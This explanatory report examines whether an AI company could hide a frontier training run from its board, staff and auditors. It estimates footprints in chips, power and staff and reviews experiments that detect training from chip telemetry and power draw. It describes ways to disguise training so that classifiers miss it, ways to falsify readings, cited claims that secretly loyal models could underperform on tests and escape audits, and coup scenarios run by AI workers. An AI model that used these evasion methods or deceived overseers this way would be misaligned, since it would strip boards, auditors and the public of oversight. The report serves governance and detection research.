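# Can an AI company hide a large training run from its own board, staff and auditors?

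## What a secret training run would be and who could notice it

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers, and a training run is the computation that sets them. The largest runs of their time, called frontier runs, use a great many specialised chips for weeks or months, and only a handful of companies can afford one. The question is whether the leaders of such a company could train a powerful model without its directors, accountants, engineers, outside auditors or suppliers finding out.

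Suppose a chief executive asks four engineers to train a new model and tell no one. The company already runs a large cluster, one or more halls of chips wired together to work as one machine. The engineers submit the job under the name of an ordinary project, so anyone who checks would think the chips are preparing material for next year's product. Some weeks later, they have a model that only the five of them can use. At the next board meeting, the directors approve a computing budget that includes the cost of the run under another heading.

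This scenario is invented, and it could go wrong at almost every step. Another team might want the chips, an invoice might not match the plan, or one of the four engineers might talk.

### What the chips might be doing

A model's weights are numbers that set how strongly its small processing units affect one another, and training repeatedly adjusts them to reduce errors in the model's output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. In pre-training, which is what most people mean by a training run, developers feed the model enormous quantities of text, images or audio for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, they then shape the model's behaviour by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Post-training usually needs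 less computing and much more human labour than pre-training, but it also changes the weights.

Inference is the use of a finished model. When someone asks a chatbot to plan a holiday, the chips run the model without changing its weights. The company's own staff also use models this way, sometimes on a very large scale. Evaluation is inference done to test how good a model is or whether it can do something dangerous, and developers often alternate it with rounds of post-training. Synthetic data generation is inference in which one model writes material that will later be used to train another. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

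All of these jobs can run on the same chips in the same building, so a busy cluster proves little by itself, and a manager could hide a training run by labeling it as one of several legitimate jobs. This has become slightly easier because heavy computing other than pre-training is now normal. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from ever larger pre-training runs.

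### Three meanings of "secret"

Arguments about secret models often run together three situations that have little in common.

Some models are merely unreleased. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level, and the public knew about it although nobody outside the company could use it. Most frontier models spend some time unreleased. In the essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, guesses that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. Employees may use the model throughout that period, and the board may have seen a demonstration.

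A company can also compartment a model, so that most of its own staff know little or nothing about it. SiliconANGLE (2025) described a system at OpenAI called "tenting", under which only people admitted to a project receive information about it. OpenAI developed its reasoning model o1 this way. According to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, only cleared employees could discuss o1 in shared parts of the office, and some staff found the rules almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. These rules protect against theft, and a company can adopt them with its board's full approval.

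Concealing a model differs from compartmentalizing it because it means deceiving people who were entitled to know. Directors are entitled to know because their job is to supervise the chief executive, and auditors are entitled to honest answers because they cannot vouch for the accounts without them. In the invented scene, the false project name and the misleading budget line are deceptive, but the four engineers' silence is only compartmentalization.

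Compartments make concealment easier. Staff learn not to ask about projects outside their own compartment, and a chief executive who refuses to explain a project can point to a policy that everybody already accepts. But compartments are not evidence of deceit, and the o1 case doesn't show whether OpenAI's directors knew about the project.

A company might also admit that a model exists but hide how capable it is or whom it serves. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests when nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. The paper counts an executive at an AI company among the possible beneficiaries. Such a loyalty could exist in a model that everyone at the company knows about, and adding it might take very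 little computing.

### Who could notice

A frontier company has more potential witnesses than its organisation chart suggests, and each of them sees a different part of the work.

- Cluster engineers see which jobs run, on how many chips and for how long, because the scheduler (the software that hands out chips) logs it, and they also see telemetry, the routine readings of power, temperature and memory use.
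- Researchers on other teams see how long their own jobs wait, and which colleagues have stopped talking about their work.
- Security staff see who has asked for access to which systems, and whether someone has switched off a monitor or a log.
- Finance staff see invoices, budgets and the gap between what a project was supposed to cost and what it did cost.
- Internal auditors, who are employees with the task of checking the company's own procedures, can ask to see how a payment or a permission came about.
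- Outside auditors, from an independent accounting firm, see samples of transactions and contracts and the explanations that managers give for them.
- Directors see what the executives present to them, along with anything they think to ask for and any complaint that reaches their audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts.
- Cloud providers, where the company rents its chips, see how much capacity the customer has reserved and used.
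- Landlords see the building, its cooling equipment and the people who come and go.
- Utilities see the electricity meter.

Most of these people can see how many chips, dollars or megawatts are being used, but few can see what for. An electricity company can tell that a site draws a great deal of power, but not which model the power is used for. Even a cluster engineer may see only a job's name and size, and the name can easily be chosen to mislead. To catch a concealed run, somebody generally has to notice that the amount of resources used doesn't fit the stated purpose, and the people who know one often don't know the other.

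In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of the computing power it then had to Superalignment, a team that worked on controlling future, much more capable AI. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the company had not fulfilled the promise and that its leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. So leaders can divert computing power from a group that has a public claim to it. The team noticed the shortage, and the story was in the press within a year, but nothing in the account suggests that team members could tell from the shortage what the chips were being used for instead.

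### The argument behind the question

People worry about secret training runs because of how a hidden model might be used. The research organisation Forethought, which studies the consequences of advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this technology could let one person or a very small group seize control of a state, even an established democracy. Much of the paper concerns soldiers and heads of state, but two of the mechanisms it describes start inside an AI company.

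Senior leaders could gain exclusive access to a company's newest models. Many employees now use these models for their work, and the public gets a restricted version some months later. Forethought expects companies to restrict access as models become more dangerous, but the restrictions may not bind the chief executive, who can demand unmonitored use on the ground that it saves time or reduces legal exposure. If AI systems take over the research, most human researchers will no longer need access. Senior leaders also influence how the company divides its computing power, and can direct more of it to their own projects. They may be able to hide the result, too. When Forethought's report appeared in April 2025, no rule required a company to disclose publicly what its internal models could do, and a model loyal to its makers could deliberately underperform on tests.

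The other mechanism is a secret loyalty. A chief executive with a workforce of obedient AI systems could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then build it into the next, until a government or an army was using one of these models.

Forethought says its argument depends on AI much more capable than the systems of 2025. It concedes that building a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would have been very difficult then, because the work took a lot of technical labour and models' attempts at deception were crude and easy to discover. That makes human colleagues the main safeguard. A plot is harder to hide in a company that needs hundreds of people to build a model than in one that needs a dozen, so the danger grows as colleagues leave.

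Experiments have so far tested whether an inspector could find a secret loyalty in a finished model. According to the ICML paper, researchers can already train secret loyalties into open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) so that the loyalties escape black-box auditing, which examines a model only through its outputs. These results are much weaker evidence about whether colleagues would notice someone training in the loyalty, because a researcher with a downloaded model doesn't have to hide the work from a finance department.

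Most of what has been written about the human side of a secret run is fiction. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* imagines a chief executive who collects administrative permissions over a month, then gets the rest from a few compliant employees by telling them he is running a confidential inquiry into insider threats. Once the monitors are off, copies of an AI system do the retraining. The story assumes a single company with a large lead, AI that reliably takes on the goals its trainers choose, and poor tools for checking what those goals are. The group's members guess that the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator through AI is between 2% and 20%, provided that AI itself does not take over first. Even with superhuman AI to do the work, the chief executive in the story has to lie to somebody in security, and the essay attributes his success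 to weak monitoring.

As a remedy, Forethought wants AI projects to tell a significant number of employees, members of the executive and legislative branches, and independent auditors what their systems can do, who is using them, for what purpose, and with how much computing power. It also wants the projects to have strong, independent boards.

### Whether scale gives the game away

People who doubt that a company could keep a large training run secret usually start with its size. Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre, because it uses so much power and land that grid monitoring and satellite images will find it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a blog post that ultimately disagrees with the doubters, lists other reasons for doubt. Every additional person who knows could leak the secret.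 Companies continually need to raise money, which is easier with a product to show. Training might require contact with real customers, and foreign intelligence services would probably find out.

The post mainly argues that a company could do the work with fewer people. A handful of researchers could direct thousands of AI workers, whose memories the company can erase and whose every output it can read, while other AI systems watch the remaining staff for signs of whistleblowing. The buildings would reveal little, because a data centre that serves weak models to the public looks much like one that runs powerful models for internal use, and most of the construction would be finished before the secret work began. Selling the weaker models would meanwhile bring in money. The post still rates a secret surge of AI-driven progress "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". The AI Futures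 Project essay is more confident. It expects that a few teams, plus leadership and security, would know about the most capable systems, though a model that had to learn continuously from millions of customers would clearly be an exception and hard to hide.

The two sides partly answer different questions. Rahman has a government regulator in mind, and concedes in the same paper that a small team inside one secure facility could in principle carry out a centralised training run. A regulator could learn from a satellite photograph that a data centre exists, but the board would already know because it approved the money. The writers who think secrecy is feasible worry mainly about the public and the state, and they include the company's leadership among those who know the secret. Neither essay covers what an accountant or an outside auditor would find.

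How easily a company's own people could notice a hidden run depends less on the size of the data centre than on the share of it the run takes up and the number of employees who have to help. A run that used half of the company's chips would delay nearly everyone else's work for weeks, while one that used a hundredth of them might not delay anyone.

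## How large a footprint a frontier run leaves: chips, money, power and people

We can roughly estimate from public figures how much of a company's computing a hidden run would take up. The size of a run is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. As of mid-2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing in the AI industry, was the one that produced Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some outsiders guess that the biggest models of 2026 took two or three times as much.

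### Two runs, worked through

Suppose a company does a training run the size of Grok 4's on the H100, an Nvidia chip with well-documented rental prices. At its peak, an H100 does 989 trillion FLOP a second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. Real runs fall well short of that because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 35% of peak, one chip does about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the run takes 400 million chip-hours. To finish in 100 days, the company needs 167,000 chips running continuously. If each chip, with its share of the surrounding equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the run draws about 230 megawatts. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $0.8 billion.

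A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is fifty times smaller. The same steps give 8 million chip-hours, 3,300 chips, a little under 5 megawatts and $16 million. A run this size can still produce a serious model. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

The 35% is the least certain of these assumptions. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, post-training that rewards good outputs. At 15%, the large run would need about 940 million chip-hours. Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok 4 is much lower, at 246 million chip-hours, $490 million and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which implies that the chips reached about 57% of their 16-bit peak. Epoch warns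 that its figures rest largely on vague public statements by xAI. The number of chip-hours is therefore uncertain by a factor of almost four.

The power figure is more reliable. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the power draw of an installed H100 at about 1.45 kilowatts. It counts the newer Nvidia GB200 as 2.53 H100s and puts its draw at about 2.09 kilowatts. A company with GB200s could therefore do the large run on 66,000 chips and about 140 megawatts. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which these chips do twice as fast, could at best halve the power needed.

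Prices have moved the other way. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October 2026 and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. At $2.74, the large run costs $1.1 billion and the small one $22 million. A big AI company probably pays less, since it signs long contracts and uses some cheaper chips alongside Nvidia's. Epoch AI put Anthropic's effective price in 2024 at about $1.95.

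| | Large run (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | Small run (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip-hours at 35% of peak | 400 million | 8 million |
| H100 chips for 100 days | 167,000 | 3,300 |
| Power on H100s | 230 MW | 4.7 MW |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $0.8 billion | $16 million |
| Cost at $2.74 per chip-hour | $1.1 billion | $22 million |
| GB200 chips for 100 days | 66,000 | 1,300 |
| Power on GB200s | 140 MW | 2.8 MW |

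Volatile rental prices make hidden computing costs easier to explain. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that put the rise in rents since January 2026 at 35% for the H100 and 120% for the newer B200. An executive could blame such increases for computing costs a third over budget. But scarcity also makes chips hard to rent elsewhere. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history that lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. Nobody could have found 167,000 of them at short notice that spring, so a large hidden run would have had to use chips the company already had.

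### Why the share matters more than the size

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic doesn't publish the split, and says it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

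At $2 per chip-hour, the large run would make up about 9% of the whole bill and 13% of the part for training, research and internal use. The small run would make up 0.2% and 0.3%, respectively. At the October rental price, the large run's shares would rise to 12% and 19%, while the small run's would stay below 0.5%.

The large run takes a bigger share of the chips while it is running than it does of the bill, because the bill covers six months and the run lasts only 100 days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. The large run would occupy about 14% of that, or 10% of OpenAI's 1.74 million. The small run would occupy one in 350 of Anthropic's chips.

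These percentages matter more than the dollars because the company pays for its chips whether or not anyone hides a run on them. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its spending to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, and that this capacity did not rise and fall with demand. A hidden run on these chips would add no invoice, and it would hardly change the electricity bill if the chips would have been busy anyway. But it would leave less computing for everyone else. Anthropic told investors that customers consistently want more computing than it has, so if a hidden run took one chip in seven for three months, customers or researchers would notice the shortage and ask why. If it took one chip in 350, the shortage would probably be smaller than the normal daily changes in who uses which chips. The smaller run might also cost too little for accountants to consider it material, meaning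 large or serious enough to matter to a reasonable investor.

A run of a given size becomes easier to hide as a company grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The large run would have needed more chips than OpenAI had in 2023, 43% of its chips in 2024 and a tenth in 2025. But Epoch also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly five times a year since 2020, slightly faster than OpenAI's fleet. Company growth therefore does little to hide a run meant to produce the best model in the world, but it makes a run the size of last year's best much easier to hide. A run of that size may be enough for some purposes, since better methods can make up for having fewer chips. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5.

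It may be better to compare a run with the chips at one site than with the company's whole fleet. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's largest known site, a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for it, had the equivalent of 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025. If the large run had to fit there, it would take more than a third of the machines, and the people who normally use that site would be affected far more than the company average suggests. The culprits could instead spread the large run over 300 days, which would take only 56,000 chips, less than 5% of the fleet, but they would then have to keep the secret three times as long.

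### What the other chips are doing

A large training run is easier to hide in a busy fleet if much of the fleet's work is experimental, because few people can say what an experiment ought to cost. The best public evidence is Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research computing, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of actual research spending, and added this to the training figure to get about $5 billion for research and development. It separately estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released between the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025 cost only about $500 million in total. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90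 to 165 days.

The other nine-tenths went on trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. These numbers are rough because the spending figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection, and because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research. For 2025, Epoch has only a coarser estimate, which divides OpenAI's computing about evenly between R&D and inference.

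To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu looked at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their computing costs when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model; without it, the share falls to about 12%. All three figures are shares of spending, not FLOP, and they probably understate the final runs' share of the actual work, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

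In 2024, a hidden run as large as those for all of OpenAI's released models combined would have raised the company's research computing by only a tenth. A manager could have called it a scaling experiment, the most common kind of work there. This is the strongest numerical argument that a company could hide such a run, but it depends on the secret team not needing experiments of its own. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, on why companies experiment before a big run: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". A secret team that wanted to go beyond the company's public models might have to do that search too, and if it resembled OpenAI's in 2024, the footprint could be ten times that of the final run.

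A team that copies the company's latest recipe avoids most of this cost. Denain and Wu point out that competitors can reproduce a result for a fraction of the original price once they know what works. An insider with access to the code and training data is better placed to do this than any competitor.

Retraining a finished model can cost far less still. OpenAI made its reasoning models by further training existing ones, and Epoch AI's estimates of the compute this took range from 1% to 30% of the original model's. One percent of 10²⁵ FLOP is 80,000 chip-hours if the chips run at 35% of peak, or about 280,000 chip-hours (some $560,000) at 10% of peak, which is more realistic for reinforcement learning. Lee (2025) calculated that a single site could complete more than 20 training runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, a frontier model in 2023 (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20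 GPT-4-scale training runs*). A half-million-dollar retraining job would not be noticeable in totals.

### How many people would have to know

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the newsletter thezvi's reading of the S-1. Most of them have no part in training a model, and a secret model doesn't need a sales team, a price list or a help page. Published contributor lists don't reliably show how many people train a model, because they tend to also credit those who tested it or prepared it for release.

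A training run needs people to supply the code, assemble the data, reserve the chips (which takes authority) and restart the job when hardware fails. Four people could plausibly do this for the small run. Dividing Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 by its staff in September 2026 gives about 225 H100-equivalents per employee, so the small run's 3,300 chips would be about fifteen people's share. This figure is crude, since many of the chips serve customers and most employees train nothing, but it suggests that a small research group could use that many without looking odd. The large run would take about 740 people's share. It would use so many machines that some would always be failing, and the technicians who replaced them would come to know the job well, even if it had a false name.

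AI could further reduce the number of people a run needs. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, repeats the company's claims that it merges more than 80% of its production code through Claude and that its engineers ship eight times as much code a day as they did between 2021 and 2024. These are Anthropic's claims about its own product, and it had good reason to impress investors. They also measure code rather than research, and a company could write eight times as much code while the same people decide what to train and why. Anthropic nevertheless expects to automate much more. In thezvi's reading, the core of the business plan in the S-1 is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

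Formal models of how long a secret lasts use the number of people who know it as a main input. Replacing staff with AI would reduce that number, and the AI workers might also keep the secret better than the people they replace. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes an imaginary researcher on a secret military project in North Korea who can't leave the site for years, takes regular lie-detector tests, and suspects that the news she gets about the rest of the project is false. Such measures are expensive and make people work badly, but the post predicts that equivalent controls on AI workers would cost very little. It also describes how the humans might leave without anyone noticing. The company could move junior researchers to unrelated teams as AI took over their work, or dismiss them and say that it wanted a smaller, more talented staff. An employee who did speak out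 might not be believed, because people in the industry make extravagant claims about AI all the time.

One reviewer of the post objected that AI companies respect their employees' wishes and change too slowly to reorganise like this, which the author counted as only a small point against his argument. A commenter said that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of the AI doing the research. This weakens the case for AI workers more than the commenter suggested. An AI worker's instructions and output exist as text that the company can store, so somebody has to delete it or keep it from colleagues, whereas two engineers talking in a corridor leave no record. The author also admits in a footnote that AI workers will do unpleasant tasks only to the extent that the company can check that they are doing them.

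Replacing people with AI means fewer people know about a run, but computing becomes a larger share of its footprint because AI workers also use chips. The post's guess is that a secret surge of AI-driven research might cost anywhere from $70 million to $2 trillion, with a main case of $10 billion to $100 billion. Even $10 billion is more than Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. According to the post, somebody might notice far more inference than a company's customers could account for, but this would be hard for the public, who don't know how much computing each model needs or how much customers use it. Finance staff and cluster engineers can find out both, and to them a $10 billion project would be the company's largest activity. AI workers would help much more in hiding a $16 million run than a $10 billion one.

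## Experiments that try to tell training from other computing

In the invented scene, four engineers hide a training run under the name of an ordinary project. This fails if someone can tell from the chips alone that a model is being trained. Most researchers who have tested whether this is possible were thinking of treaties, under which a government that agreed to limit training would have to convince other governments that its data centres were doing something else. An auditor inside an AI company has a different problem, but could use the same measurements.

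### How training differs from inference

Inference consists of forward passes, in which the chips run an input through the model's layers one by one to compute an output. Training starts the same way, but the chips then compare the output with the correct answer and go back through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it. The chips then update the weights and start the next step with new examples.

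During the forward and backward passes, the chip calculates almost continuously. During the weight update, it mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, which takes less power. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the update makes training stand out most. Training also needs more memory, because the chip has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. The chip can save space by discarding some of these results and recalculating them later. *On the Stability of Power Systems with AI Data Centers* (2026) models this recalculation as a separate stage with its own power level.

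Large training runs also have distinctive network traffic, because each chip works on a share of the job and must exchange results with the others before continuing. The chips wait for the slowest one, so the whole cluster speeds up and slows down together, and its power draw rises and falls. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows this pattern in measurements from eight servers training a model with 70 billion weights. *EasyRider* (2026), which describes a system for smoothing such swings, reports that a large cluster can shed 80% to 95% of its load within a fraction of a second, and does so every few seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the swing at about 667 watts per H100. At that rate, a site's demand would jump repeatedly by about 110 megawatts during a run on 167,000 chips and by about 2 megawatts during a run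 on 3,300 chips.

Power use is less regular during inference. A chip first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation and power, and then writes the answer one word fragment at a time, which depends more on memory speed. Requests arrive at random and the servers keep changing which ones they process together, so power use rises and falls without a regular pattern. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) suggests that fewer servers work in step during inference, which would also make the swings smaller.

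Some inference nevertheless looks a lot like training. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 286 jobs that involved no training and measured how much arithmetic the chip did for each piece of data it fetched from memory. In 101 of them, this ratio fell within the range typical of training, and it was especially close when a model was reading prompts. A detector therefore has to look at how several measurements change over time.

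### Readings from the chip's own sensors

Nvidia's chips constantly output readings of their own condition. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these readings once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going in and out. They did this for 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They then built a classifier from 400 decision trees, which vote on whether each 30-second stretch of a recording is training or something else.

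The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on runs it had not seen. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. It also recognised training on a type of chip it had never seen, as long as the researchers had built it on data from the other eight types.

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier against cheating over five rounds. In each round they invented new ways to disguise training as other computing, then rebuilt the classifier with examples of them, ending with 20 families of disguise. The rebuilt classifier recognised every family it had examples of, but a real cheat would try to use one that nobody had catalogued. They therefore left one family at a time out of the examples and tested the classifier on it. On average it still recognised 95.2% of the disguised training, or 92.2% if the average includes disguises made by someone who had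 studied the classifier's inner workings. It caught only 42.6% of the hardest family. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over as many as eight chips, which matters because any large run needs far more than eight.

All of this assumes the readings are true, but they come through software, and someone who controls the machine could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say a regulator would need tamper-resistant hardware to rule this out. Inside a company, a chief executive would probably need an engineer with administrative rights to help falsify them, so another person would know the secret.

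### Measurements from outside the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the problem of false readings by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a successor to the H100. The probe measured the current about ten million times a second, without relying on the chip or its software. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 publicly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted these into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

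They then made another 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise, each of which slowed training by between 28% and 69%. They tested each disguise with a classifier whose training data included the other three but not that one. The classifiers caught three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time, and the hardest one between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks specifically for traces of a weight update increased the rate for the hardest one to at least 98%. They set the rule so that it gave no false alarms on their own recordings, but it gave some on recordings they had kept back.

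The slowdown from disguising a training run matters more for a large run than for a small one. If the slowdown on one chip carries over to a whole cluster, the large run would need between 560 million and 1.3 billion chip-hours instead of 400 million. To finish in 100 days, it would take up a fifth to nearly half of Anthropic's estimated fleet, instead of a seventh. Colleagues would notice the shortage of chips long before anyone measured the power draw. The small run would grow from 8 million chip-hours to between 11 and 26 million and would still occupy less than 1% of the fleet. At $2 per chip-hour, the extra computing would cost $6 million to $36 million.

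A meter on a building's power cable would be much cheaper to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that looks for the regular rhythm of training in a building's power use, even when that rhythm drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of the eight kinds of disguise they tried defeated the method. At its strongest, this disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. Small training experiments also suggested that the disguise would require 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model.

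This is promising, but the power data came from a simulation. The simulation assumes that one job uses 90% of the computing power, and that the inspector wants to know whether that job is training or inference. In both cases, several smaller training runs go on in the background, and the method treats them as normal. The small run would use 0.7% of the machines at Anthropic's Indiana campus, so a meter like this would presumably treat it as background too. Other equipment with a steady rhythm can also cause false alarms.

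### False alarms in a large fleet

Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that nobody had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari published a rate of 3.06% for detection using power and eight other readings. At that rate, about 3,060 of 100,000 chips running only inference would be flagged at any moment.

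If the small run were hidden on a further 3,300 chips in the same fleet, the classifier would flag about 3,260 of them, and nearly half of all flagged chips would be false positives. With 600,000 inference chips, about half of Anthropic's estimated fleet, there would be over 18,000 false positives, and only about one flag in seven would be correct. These figures are approximate because the 3.06% false-positive rate is an average over inference and all the non-AI work in the experiment. The rate for a real company's customer traffic could be much higher or lower.

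An analyst could do better by ignoring isolated flags. A hidden run would occupy a block of connected chips for weeks, so 3,000 flags in one part of the building would be more suspicious than 3,000 scattered ones. This works only if the false flags are scattered, and they might not be. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. On Kimpson's own recordings, the classifier that had learned from disguised training labelled every stretch of prompt-reading as training, which is surprising because Gargiulo and Kulp had used the same kind of work as their examples of inference. The other classifier flagged only 2.4% of the prompt-reading, but it completely missed one of the hidden training runs. If a company gave prompt-reading its own machines, a classifier like the first would flag whole halls of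 them.

The comparison isn't quite fair to Gargiulo and Kulp, because Kimpson used different equipment and a different model. But an auditor who buys a ready-made detector would face the same mismatch, and couldn't have predicted from either classifier which kind of mistake to expect.

Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but lets more training through. Requiring several suspicious stretches in a row also reduces false alarms. Kimpson did this with his own detector and got one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted use, though the chip was idle for almost all of that time. Even at that rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would set off about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A single meter for the whole building, with a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period, would produce about three a day. Somebody could investigate that many, but the meter would probably miss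 the small run.

### What nobody has tested

No published detection experiment of this kind has used a whole cluster. Rahman and Tajdari never used more than eight chips at once, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. Large runs might be easier to detect because their chips exchange so much data. Rahman and Tajdari tested only Nvidia chips, and they point out that Google and Amazon make their own. A company with several suppliers would need a detector for each.

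Reinforcement learning is a more serious omission because it mixes two kinds of work. The model attempts a task many times, and the chips then adjust its weights to make the good attempts more likely. None of Rahman and Tajdari's 867 training runs used reinforcement learning, and neither did any of Gargiulo and Kulp's.

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its attempts at a task through ordinary inference. If a company runs this step on one group of chips and updates the weights on another, most of the chips in the job behave just like chips that serve customers, and only the smaller group updating the weights does anything a detector would recognise as training. Even if the same chips do both, they may spend most of their time generating attempts. This fits with Denain and Wu's assumption that chips run further below their peak speed in reinforcement learning than in pre-training.

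Evaluation and synthetic data generation use the same kind of inference as reinforcement learning, but without updating the model afterwards. Power measurements don't show whether someone will discard an answer, grade it or train on it. To distinguish a large evaluation from reinforcement learning, an auditor would have to find the chips that do the updates, and a detector that samples chips at random might miss them.

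Training may no longer be the only thing worth detecting. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that a developer can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts, sometimes using as much computing as a small training run. In Ansari's example, a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model did more work each time someone used it. An executive with private access to such a model could use a lot of computing on a secret project without training anything, and even a perfect training detector would not flag it.

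### Training that nobody approved

The experiments were designed for places where training is forbidden or at least undeclared. An AI company trains models all the time, often only as an experiment, so even a flawless detector would flag the hidden run along with every legitimate one. An auditor needs to know whether someone with the proper authority approved a particular run, so the physical measurements are useful only if the auditor can compare them with a list of what the chips are supposed to be doing.

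The four engineers, for example, claimed that the chips were preparing material for next year's product, which sounds like synthetic data generation and therefore inference. If an auditor found the power pattern of training on those chips, the label would be wrong and the engineers would have to explain why. If they had called the job a scaling experiment, which is a kind of training, the measurements would have matched the label and the auditor would have moved on.

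Kimpson's own detector comes closest to this kind of comparison. He recorded the current drawn by one H200 while it was reading prompts, writing answers or idle, and built a model of these permitted activities. The detector raises an alarm when the current does not fit the model, so it needs no examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the training in his tests, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within about three seconds. But an alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. The detector was also in alarm 99.8% of the time during harmless non-AI work that was not among the permitted activities.

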